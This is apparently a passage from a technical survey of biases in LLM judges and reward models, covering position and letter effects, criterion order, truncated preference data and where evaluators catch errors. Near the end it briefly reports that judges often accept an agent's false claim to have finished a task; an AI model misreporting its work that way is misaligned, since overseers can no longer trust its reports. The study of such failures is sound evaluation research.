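In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested how flip rates change as judges improve. On LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark of 419 pairs, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped on 32.0% of pairs. Four successive releases of the much stronger MiniMax M2 flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four. Across the eight judges in the main comparison, more accurate judges tended to flip less often (correlation −0.96).

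Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic. When a judge flips on a pair with one correct answer, it is wrong in one of the two orders, so a judge that flips on 32% of pairs can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders. But Qwen3-1.7B was right only 46% of the time, far below that limit, so the limit can't fully explain the correlation. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still biased, and the results for MiniMax M2.7 in *Reliability without Validity* (18.1% and 15.6%) are consistent with that conclusion.

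The newest judges with published measurements still change verdicts when two answers are swapped. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Three of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, are from the late-2026 model generations. Each judge read every battle in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie unless the same model won in both. They ran 500 of the battles three times in total. The last column of the table compares each judge's ranking of nine models with the ranking from human votes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

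| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | Same result in all three runs | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.6% | 86.8% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.4% | 84.5% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 94.2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.5% | 80.7% | 0.17 |

These rates include cases where a win in one order became a tie in the other, so they aren't directly comparable with the flip rates for judges that had to pick a winner. They also don't show that Claude Opus 5.5 is more biased than Opus 4.6, which flipped on 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs, because the pairs and the prompt were different.

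Noise accounts for more of the verdict changes in some judges than in others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result in every repeat, so nearly all of its changes after a swap (14.2%) must come from the order. Opus 5.5 gave a different result in at least one of three runs for 13.2% of the repeated battles, so some of its changes after a swap (10.6%) are probably due to chance.

Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones changed their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped. But Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite matched the human ranking more closely than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 did, so a judge that is less affected by order doesn't necessarily agree more with people. Han and Kim add that agreeing with Arena voters is not the same as being correct.

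Other tests from September 2026 found less consistency. *mimeo* (2026) compared answers written with and without instructions compiled from experts' public writing. Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro on 54% to 79%, depending on the experiment and on what the judge had to decide. Ties were possible, so the chance level isn't 50%. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight judges to compare chatbot answers that contain advertising, using six criteria. Swapping the answers produced an inconsistent verdict 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% for the best judge. The rate was 28.9% when the answers labelled their advertisements and 33.9% when they didn't.

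### Do flips on near-ties matter?

If two answers are equally good, a flipped verdict doesn't make a worse answer win. Flips are concentrated among pairs of similar quality, so a developer might reasonably ignore them.

Verdict changes cancel out in some averages. In *JEV versus LLMs*, about 9% of verdicts flipped, but the statements' scores in the two orders had a correlation of 0.98. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, four of its 80 results depended on the order, but Vicuna's win rate was 92.5% in both orders because the changes went equally in each direction.

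Flips cancel like this if they favor the first and second positions equally often, or if each model comes first equally often. They don't cancel when the judge favors one position and the same model always comes first. This is how GPT-4 could prefer Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions in one order and 23.8% in the other. Adding questions wouldn't remove the bias, because the judge would favor the same position on those too.

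Some leaderboards compare every model with a single baseline. If the baseline always comes second and the judge favors the first answer by the same amount on every pair, every model's score rises. The models' ranking should mostly stay the same, but some will appear to beat the baseline when they don't.

But position bias varies from pair to pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical plain answers in both orders, and they declared a tie every time, as Zheng and colleagues had also found with identical answers in 2023. Order mattered only when one of the two answers contained what looked like citations. A model that often cites sources could therefore gain or lose from its position when a plainer model would not, which could change their ranks.

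Judges are also most needed for close pairs, since it's usually clear which of two very unequal models is better. In Han and Kim's study, human votes gave no statistically clear winner for ten of the 33 pairs of models, and the win rates for those ten were within 10 points of 50%. GPT-6 Luna's verdict changed with the order on 21.5% of battles. If every change had favoured the answer shown first, always showing the same model first would have moved its win rate by almost 11 points, enough to reverse the result for any of the ten pairs. This is an upper limit, because Han and Kim don't report which way the changes went. The shift doesn't affect their own results, since they ran both orders.

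Every JudgeBench pair has one correct answer and one incorrect one, so the objection is also wrong to assume that answers a judge can't separate are equally good. *Will the Judge Flip?* compared four judges' verdicts in the original order with the correct labels. The judges were right 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap. On pairs where it flipped, they were right 47% to 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the four, flipped on half of the pairs.

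## Does the order of options, criteria and scores in the prompt matter?

Even with only one response to grade, a verdict can depend on the order of the scores, criteria or answer options in the prompt.

### The order of the scores

Xu and colleagues tested six open models as judges. Each judge read a response and five score descriptions, wrote feedback, and then picked a score from 1 to 5. If the list always runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last place can't be told apart from a preference for high scores. So each judge scored every response ten times, with the list in a different order each time. Five of the orders were rotations (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1, and so on), and the other five were rotations of the reversed list. Every score therefore appears in every place twice. A judge that considers only content gives a response the same score all ten times, so it picks each place 20%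 of the time.

The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last places on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of short stories.

| Judge | First, SummEval | Last, SummEval | First, HANNA | Last, HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
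| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option almost three times as often as the first. The last position would get 20% of the grades if only content mattered, so at least 11% of the judge's grades must have gone to the last option because of its position. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias. Larger models weren't reliably less biased, since the larger Gemma model was more biased than the smaller one. Xu and colleagues didn't test the newest closed models.

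A judge that favors the last option, like Gemma-3-27B, should grade more generously when a rubric runs from 1 to 5, because the top grade comes last, and more harshly when the same rubric runs from 5 to 1. The size of this effect is uncertain because the measured preference is an average that includes orders like 3-4-5-1-2, which real rubrics are unlikely to use.

Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the content of the response, the judge's overall tendency to give each score, and the score's position in the prompt. For Gemma-3-27B, the position terms had a standard deviation of 0.72 in log-odds, so a score in a position one standard deviation above average has about twice the odds of being chosen as it would in an average position. For GPT-OSS-120B, the standard deviation was 0.15, which raises the odds by about 16%. The list format doesn't seem to be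 the cause, because the position terms varied 21% more on average when the same descriptions appeared as running prose.

The number of scores matters too. Xu and colleagues measured bias on a scale from 0 (the judge picks all places equally often) to 1 (it always picks the same place). On the SummEval and HANNA datasets, Gemma-3-27B's bias rose by about half, from what works out at about 0.15 with five scores to 0.220 with nine. They reported that it roughly doubled, from 0.114, but that five-score figure also covers datasets where this judge was less biased. For most of the judges, bias was lowest with three or five scores.

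Small changes in grades can also change which response wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt in two ways, by their grades with the usual 1-to-5 list and by their average grades over the ten lists. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the top response differed on 21% to 38% of prompts, so a judge with almost no average lean can still be sensitive to order on individual responses.

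Some of these changes may be less serious than they sound, because they break ties rather than reverse a clear preference. With one fixed list and no random sampling, a judge gives nearly the same whole-number grade every time, so responses often tie for first place. Averaging the grades over ten lists can break the tie and change which response ranks first.

### The order of the criteria

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judges grade each text on several criteria in one prompt, six for the stories and four for the summaries. The judges wrote only the grades, one per line. Rotating the order of the criteria had a statistically significant effect on the grades for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

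The difference between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest difference was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On the stories, the same judge graded engagement 0.52 points above its own average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. GPT-OSS-120B was barely affected by the order of scores, but its grades shifted by 0.25 to 0.30 points on average when the order of criteria changed. Developers therefore need to check a judge for each effect separately.

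In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found a similar but apparently smaller effect in tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when the judge graded clarity last rather than earlier.

A criterion's grade may depend on the grades that come before it rather than on its position. A judge that writes its grades in sequence has the earlier ones in its context when it writes the later ones. If it has just given a story a 2 for coherence, it may be less likely to give a 5 for engagement. Rotating the criteria changes both engagement's position and which grades come before it, so this experiment can't separate the two causes. In one of Padolsey's examples, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion and 4 out of 5 when it graded other criteria too, which suggests that the other criteria matter. Grading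 each criterion in a separate prompt would remove both causes, but it takes more calls to the judge.

### The order of options in a user's question

Reward models aren't given rubrics, but their prompts may contain options. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models in two formats, moving the correct answer among four options. In the multiple-choice format, the options are listed on separate lines as A to D, and each candidate response names one of them, as in "The answer is B", followed by that option's text. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct response the highest score.

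In the other version, the question ends with a sentence such as "The answer is either 12, 15, 18 or 21", and the response is just the answer. Fein and colleagues compared accuracy on this version when the correct answer was listed first and when it was listed last.

The table gives results for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The multiple-choice columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places. The sentence columns give the gap between first and last place. All figures are in percentage points.

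| Reward model | Multiple choice, GSM8K | Multiple choice, MMLU | Sentence, GSM8K | Sentence, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

Standard deviations and gaps aren't directly comparable. With four places, a standard deviation of 7.6 points means the best and worst places are roughly 13 to 22 points apart. Skywork-Llama-8B's 24.3-point gap in the sentence version is therefore larger than its multiple-choice result, but not three times as large. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the effect was much larger in the multiple-choice version. A reward model that does well with one format may do badly with the other.

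The older DeBERTa model favored the last option, while the four newer models favored the first over the last. The newer models were also much less affected on MMLU than on mathematics. One possible reason is that the mathematics responses contain no working, so the reward model has only a number to judge. If it can't distinguish the right number from the wrong ones, the order of the options has more influence, just as LLM judges flip more often on pairs they can't distinguish. Fein and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but DeBERTa's performance on a separate test is consistent with it. Given full solutions to GSM8K problems, the model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

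The experiment shows that a response's score can depend on the order in which the user mentions the options. Fein and colleagues reduced this effect in some models by removing position information from the models' internal activations. The results are not evidence that reward models favor the opening or the ending of a response, because the order varies in the user's prompt and each response is a single short answer.

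### Letters and places

In the multiple-choice version, the first option is always A and the last is always D, and the letter appears in the response. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses containing "A" would therefore seem to favor the first position. The design can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

The effect remains in the sentence version, which has no option letters. The response text there is also the same wherever the answer appears in the question. So the letters can't be the whole explanation, but it isn't clear how much of the multiple-choice effect comes from them.

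Pairwise judging usually has the same problem, because whichever answer comes first in a swap test is labeled A. If the verdict changes, the judge may be reacting to the answer's position or to its letter. The flip rates are still valid, since the verdict shouldn't change in either case, but the cause is less certain than the term "position bias" suggests.

To separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place, a tester can change the two independently, which takes four prompts per pair. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, did this with Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These models return a choice and its probabilities without writing any text. Each model judged which of two texts was funnier, which was more helpful and which was the better summary, with 1,500 pairs for each task.

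The effect of coming first is the average change in a text's probability when it moves from second to first place but keeps its letter. The effect of the letter B is the average change when a text's letter changes from A to B but its place stays the same. An ordinary swap test, in which A always comes first, measures the first effect minus the second. The last column of the table gives this difference, calculated from Agrawal and Mamidi's results for five of the nine combinations of model and task. All figures are in percentage points.

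| Model and task | Coming first | Being labelled B | Apparent first-place effect in an ordinary swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef Flash, humor | 0.0 | −8.6 | +8.6 |
| Clef Flash, summaries | 0.0 | +8.2 | −8.2 |
| Jev, helpfulness | −2.3 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Jev, summaries | −6.1 | −0.5 | −5.6 |
| Perplexity Decider, humor | +4.6 | −1.5 | +6.1 |

Clef Flash had a preference for certain letters but none for either position. An ordinary swap test would make this look like a strong preference for the first position on humor and for the second on summaries. Jev had a small preference for the second position on helpfulness, but a swap test would mostly hide it because Jev's bias against the letter B works in the opposite direction.

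These models aren't reward models or ordinary LLM judges, so the figures can't be used to correct the results of Fein and colleagues. Padolsey tested ordinary language models and found that eight of them, taken together, picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with labels that have no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it. The remaining preference could be for the second position itself.

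Labeling a scale with letters instead of numbers can also affect grades. In Padolsey's tests, the same text scored an average of 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, and the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

### Verdict first or reasons first

Prompts also set whether the judge writes its verdict or its reasons first. The written reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first, but evidence is mixed on whether that order improves judging.

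*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). With one prompt format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first, although the reasons were similar. The November 2023 version's average barely changed, from 7.69 to 7.54.

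The earlier version may have scored higher because listing the problems made the model count them. One of the prompt's special rules told the model to prioritize the number of issues. When Chen and colleagues removed the special rules, the differences between formats shrank. They didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

Asking for reasons can change a score even when the reasons come afterwards. The November 2023 version of the model gave an average score of 6.74 when the prompt asked only for a score, and 7.69 when it asked for a score followed by reasons. The model gave the score before it wrote any reasons, so the request itself must have made the difference. A fair test of order should therefore ask for reasons in both prompts.

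*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that the open model OLMo2-32B, grading text on a scale from 0 to 2, agreed more with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. This order also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10 per judgment, because the explanation was no longer needed.

The largest reported benefit from putting reasons first comes from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They tested whether irrelevant labels could sway five small open judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used two summaries written by the same model, so that neither was clearly better. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges worked in one of three ways:

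- **Direct verdict:** the judge gives a verdict and then a short explanation.
- **Criteria:** the prompt also names four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and then gives a verdict.

In one test, the judges compared a summary from a language model with one from an older summarization program. They first saw false labels for the two sources, then the true ones. When they gave a verdict directly, they changed their decision on 76% to 85% of pairs after seeing the true labels. The range was 76% to 82% with criteria, and only 5% to 22% when evidence came first.

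This is a large difference, but the methods differ in more than the order of reasons and verdict. The evidence-first method also requires quotations, fixes the notes in advance and adds numerical scores. Without any labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties with the evidence-first method, and none when they gave a direct verdict. A judge that correctly rates two summaries as equal is unlikely to change its verdict when the labels change.

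The results for ties also suggest that order matters less than it first appears. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria method as reasoning before deciding, but their printed prompt puts the verdict first, as the direct method does. Judges using it still called 71% to 84% of pairs ties, so most of the increase in ties occurred without putting the reasons before the verdict. The comparison with the direct method is unclear because the paper says that method forces the judge to pick a side, but its printed prompt allows a tie. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results.

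Tapwal and colleagues randomized the order of the summaries, so their experiment doesn't show whether writing reasons first reduces order effects. Other results suggest that it doesn't eliminate them. The judges that favored certain places in the list of scores had all written feedback before choosing a score. When Xu and colleagues added an instruction to check the response step by step, the variation between places fell by only 8%. GPT-OSS-20B's bias on the stories fell at medium reasoning effort but rose slightly again at high effort. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* similarly found that deeper reasoning made pairwise judges only slightly more consistent.

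## Do evaluators give more weight to the opening or the ending of a response?

Evaluators don't generally give more weight to either the opening or the ending of a response. Reward models can learn to predict most preference labels from the opening of each response, but several kinds of evaluator catch errors best near the end. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some experiments measured how useful a stretch of text is for training, while others measured how often a model finds a mistake in it. Few experiments have tested directly for a position effect by placing the same sentence in different parts of a response.

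### Reward models trained on the first half

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both the chosen and the rejected responses in a preference dataset to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and kept the original labels. They then trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and using the standard Bradley-Terry method. They measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench, where the responses are complete.

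| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Dropping the second half of every response lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and on the RLHFlow data it raised accuracy by more than 6 points. Keeping only a quarter of each response lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points.

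Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets. Because these models write from left to right, an early choice of approach shapes everything after it, and Qi and colleagues suspected that this alone might put the useful information at the start. In SHP, people both wrote the responses and chose between them, and the pattern was much the same.

The overall figures combine large gains and losses in RewardBench's four categories, which are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. With half of the RLHFlow text, accuracy on Reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while Chat and Safety fell slightly. With 40% of the Skywork text, Reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, but Chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. With UltraFeedback, Reasoning fell and Safety rose. The shortened Skywork data would have been a worse choice for a developer who wanted a reward model for ordinary conversation, despite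 the higher overall accuracy.

That total also depends on how the four category scores are combined. It isn't a simple average, which would put the full-text Skywork model 0.8 points ahead of the 40% model instead of 0.5 points behind. Qi and colleagues report one figure per setting and no error bars, so differences this small don't show that shorter text is better. It is safer to conclude that half of each response was nearly as useful for training as the whole.

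Accuracy falls when responses are cut shorter. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs was 88% with full text, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth gave a little over half of the full text's improvement over guessing. Truthfulness had the lowest accuracy at that length, 64% compared with 85% for full text, perhaps because false statements can appear anywhere in a response.

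DPO gave similar results. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each response. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, which is no better than before training.

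### Predicting a label from the opening

These experiments show that early text is enough to predict many labels, which isn't very surprising. If a user asks how to reset a router, and one response opens with "I can't help with that" while the other opens with the first step, a reader can tell from those lines which one people preferred. Quality also tends to be consistent throughout a response, so the first half is usually similar in quality to the rest.

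Qi and colleagues go further and describe the preference signal as concentrated in the early tokens. Their design can't establish that, because they always cut from the end and never trained a reward model on only the last half of each response. If such a model did as well as one trained on the first half, the right conclusion would be that the two halves carry much the same information.

The RLHFlow result is evidence that text after the opening does affect a reward model trained on full responses. Removing endings from the training data changed accuracy on Reasoning by 24 points. It should have made little difference if the model ignored endings. Something in the endings must have affected what the full-text model learned, and it seems to have been misleading for Reasoning.

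Nikulkov's near-chance results for outputs halfway through a response are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues. The first half can contain most of the information a model needs to predict the label, even if the model doesn't turn it into a score until the last token.

A DPO model can score part of a response without this problem, because its implied score is a sum over tokens and can be computed up to any token. Qi and colleagues used an existing DPO model to score the Skywork pairs with the responses cut off at different lengths.

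Agreement with the labels was already high when the sum covered only the early tokens, and it kept rising as the sum included later ones.

### When the trained model writes only the opening

Qi and colleagues also asked where in a response DPO changes a model's behavior. They compared a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B with the reference model it started from. At each token they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions for the next token and grows as the predictions differ. The divergence was high for the first tokens and much lower later, so the two models would continue a given opening in similar ways.

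This suggested an experiment in which the DPO model writes only the first *t* tokens and the reference model writes everything after them. A second version switches back and forth. At each token, the DPO model writes if the divergence is above a threshold, and the reference model writes if it isn't. For comparison, Qi and colleagues blended the two models at every token:

blend = softmax(log π_ref + a · log(π_DPO / π_ref))

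The blend is the reference model at a = 0 and the DPO model at a = 1. A separate reward model scored the finished responses to 1,000 prompts. Both switching methods received higher rewards than the blend at the same total divergence from the reference model.

The experiment shows that an opening strongly influences the text a language model writes after it, but not whether the reward model gives openings more weight. The reward model scored complete responses, and the reference model had read the DPO model's opening before writing the rest. If that opening lays out a sensible plan, the reference model will probably follow it and the whole response will improve, so even an evaluator that weighed every sentence equally would score it higher. To learn how the evaluator weighs an opening, a tester would have to change the opening and keep the continuation fixed.

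### Weights for individual tokens

Researchers have also tried weighting tokens unequally in DPO training, and their results seem to disagree about position. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) describes a version of DPO that gives later tokens less weight, with a constant γ controlling how fast the weight falls. This version did better than plain DPO across several benchmarks and models.

A few months earlier, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, had found weights that rise toward the end of long responses. They calculated the weights from two models rather than setting them by position. They trained one model, π⁺, on a set of preference pairs and the other, π⁻, on the same pairs with the winner and loser swapped. The weight of a token in a chosen response is π⁺ / π⁻, the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it, kept between about 0.6 and 4.5. If π⁺ gives a token a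 probability of 30% and π⁻ gives it 15%, its weight is 2. For rejected responses, the ratio is π⁻ / π⁺.

In long responses, the average weight rose with position for both chosen and rejected text. So the two models differed increasingly later in a response, and in the direction of the label. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias in their estimates. They suggest that a model has more context at later positions, which strengthens the signal there whether or not the later words matter more.

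They tried to correct it by multiplying the weight of the Nth token by 0.995^(N−1), which leaves the 200th token with 37% of its original weight. The share of responses that a safety classifier judged safe rose from 96.7% to 97.9%, and the win rate against plain DPO rose from 79.3% to 79.9%. These gains are small, but as in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, the method did better when later tokens counted for less.

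The weights in both results set how strongly each token influences training, and the best weights for training need not match how much each word matters to a reader. Neither result measures how an evaluator judges a finished response.

### Errors in the beginning, middle and end of a document

Another way to study position is to plant errors in a text and see which ones a model finds. He, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* with 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese and several thousand words long on average. GPT-4o added 15 kinds of error, such as an impossible date or a growth rate that contradicts a table, and financial experts checked them. The models being tested had to quote each faulty sentence and name the kind of error.

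He and colleagues divided each document into three parts and compared nine models on each part. Higher figures are better.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.76 | 6.01 | 9.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.52 | 4.95 | 7.23 |
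| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.48 | 2.12 | 5.45 |

He et al. conclude that models find errors best at the end, next best at the beginning and worst in the middle. Seven of the nine models did best at the end. The exceptions were Qwen3-14B, the best model in the table, which did best at the beginning, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which did best in the middle. The evidence that models do better at the beginning than in the middle is much weaker, since the averages are 7.1 for the beginning and 6.5 for the middle, compared with 10.4 for the end.

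The table doesn't name its metric, but it can't be ordinary recall, the share of all errors found, because Qwen3-14B's overall recall was about 38% and all three of its figures in the table are below 23. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing positions within a row than as detection rates. The table omits GPT-4o, which had the highest overall score in the study.

The errors also differ across the three parts. A contract may open with names and dates and close with payment terms, and a wrong date is easier to spot than two conflicting clauses. Some of the differences by position could therefore come from differences in content.

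Finding an error in a document is also only a proxy for scoring a response. A model might quote a faulty sentence when told to look for one, yet not lower the grade when asked for an overall judgment. A reward model can also lower its score for a response without being able to identify the reason.

### Errors by step number

Process reward models come closer to the scoring task, since they score each step of a solution. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce errors into correct mathematics solutions. The modified solutions averaged 13.4 steps. They tested process reward models and language models prompted to act as critics. Process reward models such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B detected errors better at later steps. The accuracy of commercial language models such as GPT-4o was about the same wherever the error was.

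Part of the improvement may occur because easier kinds of error tend to appear later. Circular reasoning first appeared at step 4.9 on average, and overconfident errors (false statements made with great confidence) at step 11.4. The open process reward models averaged 52.9 on circular reasoning and 64.2 on overconfident errors. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the commercial models also scored higher on overconfident errors (70.7, against 62.0 for circular reasoning), yet their accuracy didn't rise with step number.

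A general tendency to give later steps lower scores would also increase the share of late errors caught, without making the model any better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of incorrect ones, so it would catch more late errors if it scored every step slightly lower toward the end of a solution. Song and colleagues looked only at incorrect steps in this analysis. Accuracy on correct steps at each position would show whether the late improvement came with more false alarms.

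A high detection rate at step 10 also doesn't mean that step 10 counts for more in the final score. Each step's weight depends on how the developer combines the step scores. If the solution's score is the minimum over all steps, an undetected error at step 2 and a detected one at step 10 lead to very different scores, while a simple mean reduces the effect of either step.

### Matched sentences in different places

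Few experiments place the same sentence, or a closely matched one, at several points in a response. The most thorough is by Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*. They had Gemini 2.5 respond to 100 user requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of a response and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same point in another copy. An evaluator passes if it prefers the copy without the false or harmful statement. There was one insertion per 1,000 tokens of response length, and the full test had 7,200 pairs.

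Both copies have an extra sentence in the same spot, so an awkward interruption can't by itself explain the preference. The test leaves out mathematical reasoning, where an inserted error would break the logic, so it doesn't cover how evaluators weigh a final answer against the reasoning behind it.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on two evaluators. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a standard reward model, was more accurate when the error came toward the end, and response length made little difference. GPT-4o was more accurate when the error was near the beginning or the end than when it was in the middle, and its accuracy fell as responses grew longer.

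Skywork trained its reward model on the preference data that Qi and colleagues later truncated. The first 40% of each response in that data is enough to train a reward model with a similar overall score, yet the Skywork model, which learned from the full responses, catches errors best near the end. An evaluator can therefore be most sensitive to errors in a different part of the response from the part that is enough to predict the preference label.

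Even this test doesn't quite measure weight, because it counts how often the evaluator prefers the correct copy, not by how much. Suppose an error near the end lowers the score by 0.1 points in every pair, while an error near the beginning lowers it by 2 points in 90% of pairs and raises it slightly in the rest. The evaluator would be more accurate on late errors, even though early errors usually lower the score far more.

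The false statements also varied with position, since GPT-4o wrote each one to suit the surrounding text. The harmful statements came from a prepared list, which makes them better suited to comparing positions. If GPT-4o judged both copies in the same prompt, the end of the first copy would be in the middle of the prompt, even though it was the end of a response.

Two evaluators are too few to support a general rule, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Still, the reward model's higher accuracy near the end is consistent with the process reward models' higher accuracy at later steps, and with the results for most of the models that reviewed financial documents. No comparable set of tests has found that evaluators are most sensitive to errors in the opening.

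Generic opening phrases can raise a judge's score even though they add nothing to the answer. In the automated search for biases, the opening disclaimer and the closing "Hope this helps!" each raised a reward model's score as well, but the search didn't test either phrase in another position.

An example from Nikulkov suggests that filler at the start doesn't always help. He asked for the capital of Italy and scored the answers with a reward model trained to give meaningful scores partway through a response. "Rome" got the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score dropped during the first two words and rose sharply at the city's name. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" after "Rome" also lowered the score, though it partly recovered by the end. The model seems to favor a short answer over one with extra words at either end. However, this is only one question, and the words added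 at the start differed from those added at the end.

Under some scoring methods, the position of useful content should matter little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines training with an LLM judge that checks a response against a list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets, so a sentence that meets a criterion should earn the same points in the first line or the last, unless the criterion mentions where it should go.

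For some questions, this insensitivity to position is a defect. Physicians wrote separate criteria for the medical cases, including that a referral to emergency care not be buried in a long text. In one response from a model trained on the additive reward, the advice to call 911, which a careful reader would want in the first sentence, first appeared after 2,165 characters.

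## Do evaluators judge the conclusion more than the reasoning?

Some evaluators judge the conclusion more than the reasoning, but few ignore the reasoning altogether. Several process reward models often give their lowest score to the final step of a solution, and LLM judges often accept an agent's false claim that it finished a task. But at least one reward model's scores changed most when only the answer was left, without the reasoning.

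The conclusion is the part of a response that gives the answer or states what was achieved. It usually comes last, but a response can also open with "Yes, the lease is valid" and then give the reasons. An evaluator could therefore give extra weight to the conclusion without giving extra weight to the ending. Most experiments use mathematics solutions or records of an agent's work, where the conclusion comes last, so they can't separate the effect of the conclusion from the effect of its position.

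### Removing the reasoning or the answer

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of the input to reward models for mathematics and scored what was left. They made four cuts:

- the question
- the first half of the solution steps
- the second half of the steps
- all the steps, leaving only the final answer

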